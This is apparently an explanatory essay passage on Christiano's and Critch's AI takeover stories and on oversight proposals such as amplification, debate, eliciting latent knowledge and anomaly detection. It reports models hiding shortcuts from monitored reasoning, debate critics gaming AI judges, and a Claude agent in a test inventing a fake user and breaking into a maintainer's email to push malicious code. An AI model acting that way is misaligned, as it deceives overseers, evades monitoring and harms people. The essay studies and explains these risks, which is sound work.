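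Critch told the story several times, changing whether managers or engineers lost their jobs first and how the banks responded, but the ending stayed the same. He attributed that ending to competitive pressure rather than to any particular company. Aligning or shutting down a single AI system might therefore achieve little, just as a group walking to a restaurant will keep going if one member wanders off. People would also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

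He asked Christiano which machines in the other story were misaligned, and Christiano said all of them were. The Ponzi adviser can predict that its client will object to the fraud but commits it anyway. The machines all succeed at what they are trying to do, but none of them is trying to give people what those people want. This answer is convincing for Christiano's story because the frauds are decisions that individual systems make against their users' known wishes.

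The Production Web is harder to classify. Christiano asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't tell the board where things were heading. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to act too fast for such conversations, because rival boards had done the same. Christiano thought a company could keep serving people while losing very little competitiveness. Critch disagreed about the early stages, when a small disadvantage might determine which companies survive.

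Critch also objected to calling a system simply "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This comparison applies only if small errors compound and nobody corrects them.

Shah, who summarized both stories for his newsletter, thought that each depended on a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that fixing either failure would make the stories much less plausible. He still guessed that technical researchers would do slightly more good by working on alignment. His view that both failures are involved fits the details well, since competition explains why people keep using systems they know they can't check.

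### What penalties have taught recent models

In the 2023 talk, Christiano was less sure than in the story about what AIs would learn when people corrected their failures. If an AI wrecked the server it was running on and people gave it a low score, it might learn not to do such things, or to do them only when nobody could mark it down. Both policies avoid the penalty, and he found it "very unclear" which one training would produce. He considered the routes to takeover he described plausible, in the range of "tens of percent". If the problem was real, he expected clear experimental evidence before any disaster.

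Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. In October 2026, Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which reports that during one training run Google accidentally penalised shortcuts that appeared in this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone who had checked only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was nearly two-thirds solved. But shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

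The model may not have planned to hide anything, since the penalty favoured reasoning that left the shortcuts out. The finding also comes from a single run that penalised the model's reasoning, so it doesn't show that penalties for proven fraud would backfire too. Google must have had another way to detect the shortcuts, because it counted the ones the model didn't mention.

Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The 2021 story largely leaves out this kind of repair, in which developers keep one check out of training so that it stays informative, instead of training the AI against every new check. They will still be tempted to change the training whenever that check reveals something, which would bring back some of the same pressure. Keeping the check out of training also seems hard in practice. Anthropic disclosed in its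 August 2026 risk report that its training, too, had exposed written reasoning to grading, "quite a lot" according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How much current monitoring can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are probably not very good at acting covertly, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across many situations. The report also concedes that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. AI already does some of the checking, since automated systems monitor how staff use the models and the report includes a review of the risk assessment by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

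METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

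The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. If limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, as it does in Christiano's story.

Tests of alignment have the same weakness as the audits in the story. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. But she also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after recent misalignment incidents. Competition has not made slowing down impossible so far, though a short delay at two companies is much easier than the international halt that the people in the story needed.

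In November 2025, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current language models to be fairly well aligned. He remained worried because developers had not yet faced the hardest part of the problem, overseeing systems smarter than they are. A model may also behave well for reasons that stop applying in new situations. Good behaviour today is evidence against the view that human-feedback training always produces deception, but it is weaker evidence against Christiano's story, because the AI systems in that story also behave well for as long as people can check what they do.

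## Christiano's proposals for judging work that people cannot check

Christiano has spent much of his career looking for ways to help people check more than they can now. In 2014 he described approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate highest after long thought. Such an agent depends entirely on the overseer's judgement, so his later proposals either give the overseer AI helpers or try to find out what the AI itself has learned.

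### Amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described amplification in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). The method needs a model that can answer easy questions and a person who can split hard ones into easier ones.

1. The person divides a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
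3. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The new model becomes the helper, and the person moves on to harder questions.

Suppose a rule turns each number from 1 to 64 into another number, and the question is what 5 becomes after 32 applications. The person asks one copy of the model what 5 becomes after 16 applications, then asks another copy to apply the rule 16 more times to the result. A model that can handle 16 steps therefore provides the training data for one that can handle 32.

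The researchers tried the method on five small computing problems, including this one. The models learned without access to the correct answers, and were at worst modestly slower to learn than models trained on those answers. However, a program split the problems, and the researchers already knew a good way to split each one.

Important work may not split neatly into smaller questions. An engineer may have to think about a whole design for weeks before noticing that it is wrong. Mistakes also accumulate. If an answer depends on 100 sub-answers all being correct, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole answer has about a 37% chance. Extra checks help only with mistakes that some helper can find and will report.

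### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and training rewards the system the judge picks. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong result. The first system traces through the function, the second disputes a step that calls a software library, and the disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

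The 2018 paper also has a result from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need. If one adviser gives the judge a proof, the judge can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took. This works because the judge checks only the claim in dispute. If every claim in an argument rests on three others, ten levels deep, there are 59,049 claims at the bottom, and the judge checks one of them. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge judges the last claim correctly.

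The paper's image experiment used handwritten digits and a program as the judge. Given six random pixels from a digit, the judge named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two search programs debated by choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The honest debater had an easier task in this setting because neither debater could fake a pixel.

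### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem with debate, which they had found in practice debates between people. A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither side can find it.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the honest debater has to guess which. After five rounds of splitting, the chance of having guessed right every time is 1 in 100,000. The judge can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, because a dishonest critic could say the same about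 a correct argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the critic's task. A prover splits the question into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can judge, and the prover wins or loses in proportion to the estimator's error.

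In the prime example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore remove the benefit of hiding the flaw without finding it.

The estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving low probabilities to many of their claims. The protocol therefore needs an honest prover to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in those probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number, ρ. If each claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies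 support it has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

The theorem guarantees an honest prover with a stable argument an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is only 1/4,096, which could be a very weak training signal. The proof's bound on the estimator's computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims at each level, or about a billion for ten claims. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability was flawed, and three later co-authors found and corrected the mistake.

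### What happens when debate meets real judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a weaker one judged whether it was correct. Adding a critic helped in three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

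These models had not trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when models do. Their co-author Rohin Shah had objected to Christiano's 2019 argument. The team trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, for example, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

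Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even though its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because developers usually have no answer key they can use to decide when to stop training.

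The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer objections. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated points. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably cheat the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. Debate is therefore another proxy that needs correcting, at least with an AI judge.

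*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped human judges more than it helped most AI judges. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about unfamiliar technology. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side did not help. Accuracy started low because the study was designed so that about half the judges would begin with a false belief about the topic. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so 57.6% is still a poor basis for approving something dangerous. When groups of judges voted and the researchers weighted the votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

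Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without an assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Researchers still disagree about whether such methods could be enough. At a conference in August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, told Irving that current human institutions could not align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026).

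### The guarded diamond

Debate can bring out what an AI knows only if a debater has a reason to reveal it and can make the judge understand it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked whether people could train a system to report its knowledge directly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after different actions, and people choose actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video, the AI could have worked out that the diamond would be stolen, but people watching the predicted video would see only a diamond.

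The researchers propose adding a reporter, a network that reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. The reporter could learn either to translate what the AI knows or to predict what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Video | Answer from the AI's knowledge | Answer a person would believe | Training label |
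|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays in place | Diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| Thief openly takes it | Empty stand | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | Gone | Present | None |

Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels. If the truthful reporter and the one that imitates people both give the labelled answer a probability of 0.99 each time, each gets a penalty of about 0.01 per case, so their total scores are identical. More such cases won't separate them, because people add a label only when they know the truth, and then their beliefs match what the AI knows. If people mislabel the fake video as "present", the truthful reporter gets a penalty of about 4.6, while the one that imitates people gets 0.01.

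People could investigate some fakes and label them correctly. But a reporter could then learn to predict what those investigators would believe, and it would still be wrong about any fake that fooled them.

So the kind of reporter that training produces depends on which kind is easier to learn. The AI may represent the vault in terms that don't translate easily into "diamond", but it may already be good at predicting people. Developers could penalize slow answers, since imitating human reasoning takes computing time, but translating the AI's knowledge might take even longer. Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but nobody found a method that worked in every case the researchers could imagine.

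That standard is very demanding. The diamond example proves that the two reporters would get the same training score, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training would produce the wrong one.

### Looking for unusual reasons

ARC then tried to detect tampering without asking the AI about it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu studied heuristic arguments, which give a best estimate instead of a proof. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are unrelated and changes when somebody points out a connection.

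Suppose a vault has four cameras, and each shows the diamond 90% of the time. If the cameras were independent, all four would show it at once about 66% of the time, but they do so 90% of the time. The estimate is corrected when the argument takes into account that all four cameras point at the same diamond.

Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and sends the same false picture to all four cameras. The cameras still agree, but the presence of a diamond no longer explains why. A detector could flag that the usual explanation had failed, even if nobody had ever labelled an example of tampering. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

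The detector would need an explanation of how the AI's network produces its predictions, and researchers can't yet write one for a large model. It would also have to ignore harmless changes, such as a new light in the vault. If some of the original videos were fake, the detector might accept tampering as part of the normal explanation.

ARC's results so far are mostly theory and small experiments. In 2024 Wu and Hilton tested two approaches to estimating how often a small language model would produce a very rare output. One searched for inputs that caused the output, and the other extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both beat running the model on random inputs, but extrapolation, which is closer to what ARC hopes to do, did worse than the search.

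In another 2024 paper, Christiano and three colleagues studied hidden triggers that make a program misbehave. They showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect such triggers in every possible program, though one exists for simpler programs called decision trees. In January 2026 ARC released, as a challenge, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that researchers had not yet fully explained. Commercial language models have billions of parameters, so the detector was still a long way off.

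### Teaching a model why

Anthropic has tried a different approach, training models on the reasons for good behaviour in the hope that the models will apply those reasons where nobody can check. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

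By contrast, training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. This comparison is the most useful part of the study because it suggests that the model learned something broader from the advice than how to pass the test. Christiano's problem remains partly open, since the researchers could recognize misbehaviour in both the test and the audits. A model could learn either good principles or what people count as principled behaviour, and the two would lead it to act differently in the same situations where the two reporters in the diamond example give different answers.

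### Christiano's view in late 2026

Better graders may help for a few more model generations, but according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI. This resembles the plan Wei Dai asked about in 2021, except that people would have much less time to check the answer.

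Christiano gave three Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton called human-feedback training a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Christiano described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent put malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the code's maintainers got in its way, the agent invented another user to support its request and broke into a maintainer's email. It treated human review as an obstacle to its task, though one incident is little evidence of how often this happens.

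He also argued for slowing down immediately. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he thinks developers may already lack good enough "brakes" and should stop training bigger, smarter models while they build better brakes. In the interview with Patel, he said that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he expected the security work to take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view.

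Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, but he gave the interview as a private citizen. He wrote in September that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

His estimates over the years are easy to misread because they answer different questions.

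| Date | Estimate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, comment on *What failure looks like* | The median outcome is that people solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe | No deadline or percentage |
| 2021, interview with Filan | Failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation | Includes the chance that alignment succeeds; no deadline |
| September 2026, Christiano | 4% risk within one year, 15% within three | All things considered |
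| November 2026, first Hinton Lecture | Takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" | If development continues as fast as possible |
| November 2026, interview with Patel | Takeover risk within one year is closer to 10% than 1% | Significantly above 10% if developers go at full speed without precautions |

The 50% figure comes from *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), which adds that Christiano still considered the risk exceptionally high if governments slow development. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same figure without the three-year limit.

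The two 2026 estimates for the next year are closer than they look, because 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% when measured as a ratio. The November remark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Christiano had become more worried since September. The 2019 comment put the chance of failure over all time below one half. A 15% risk within three years is compatible with that, although it excludes later risks. The coin flip would put total risk at about half or more, but only if nobody slows down.

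His forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed much more clearly. In 2021 he gave a 5–10% chance that AI would be able to do most human work much faster within ten years, and about 50% within forty. By November 2026 he gave perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow.
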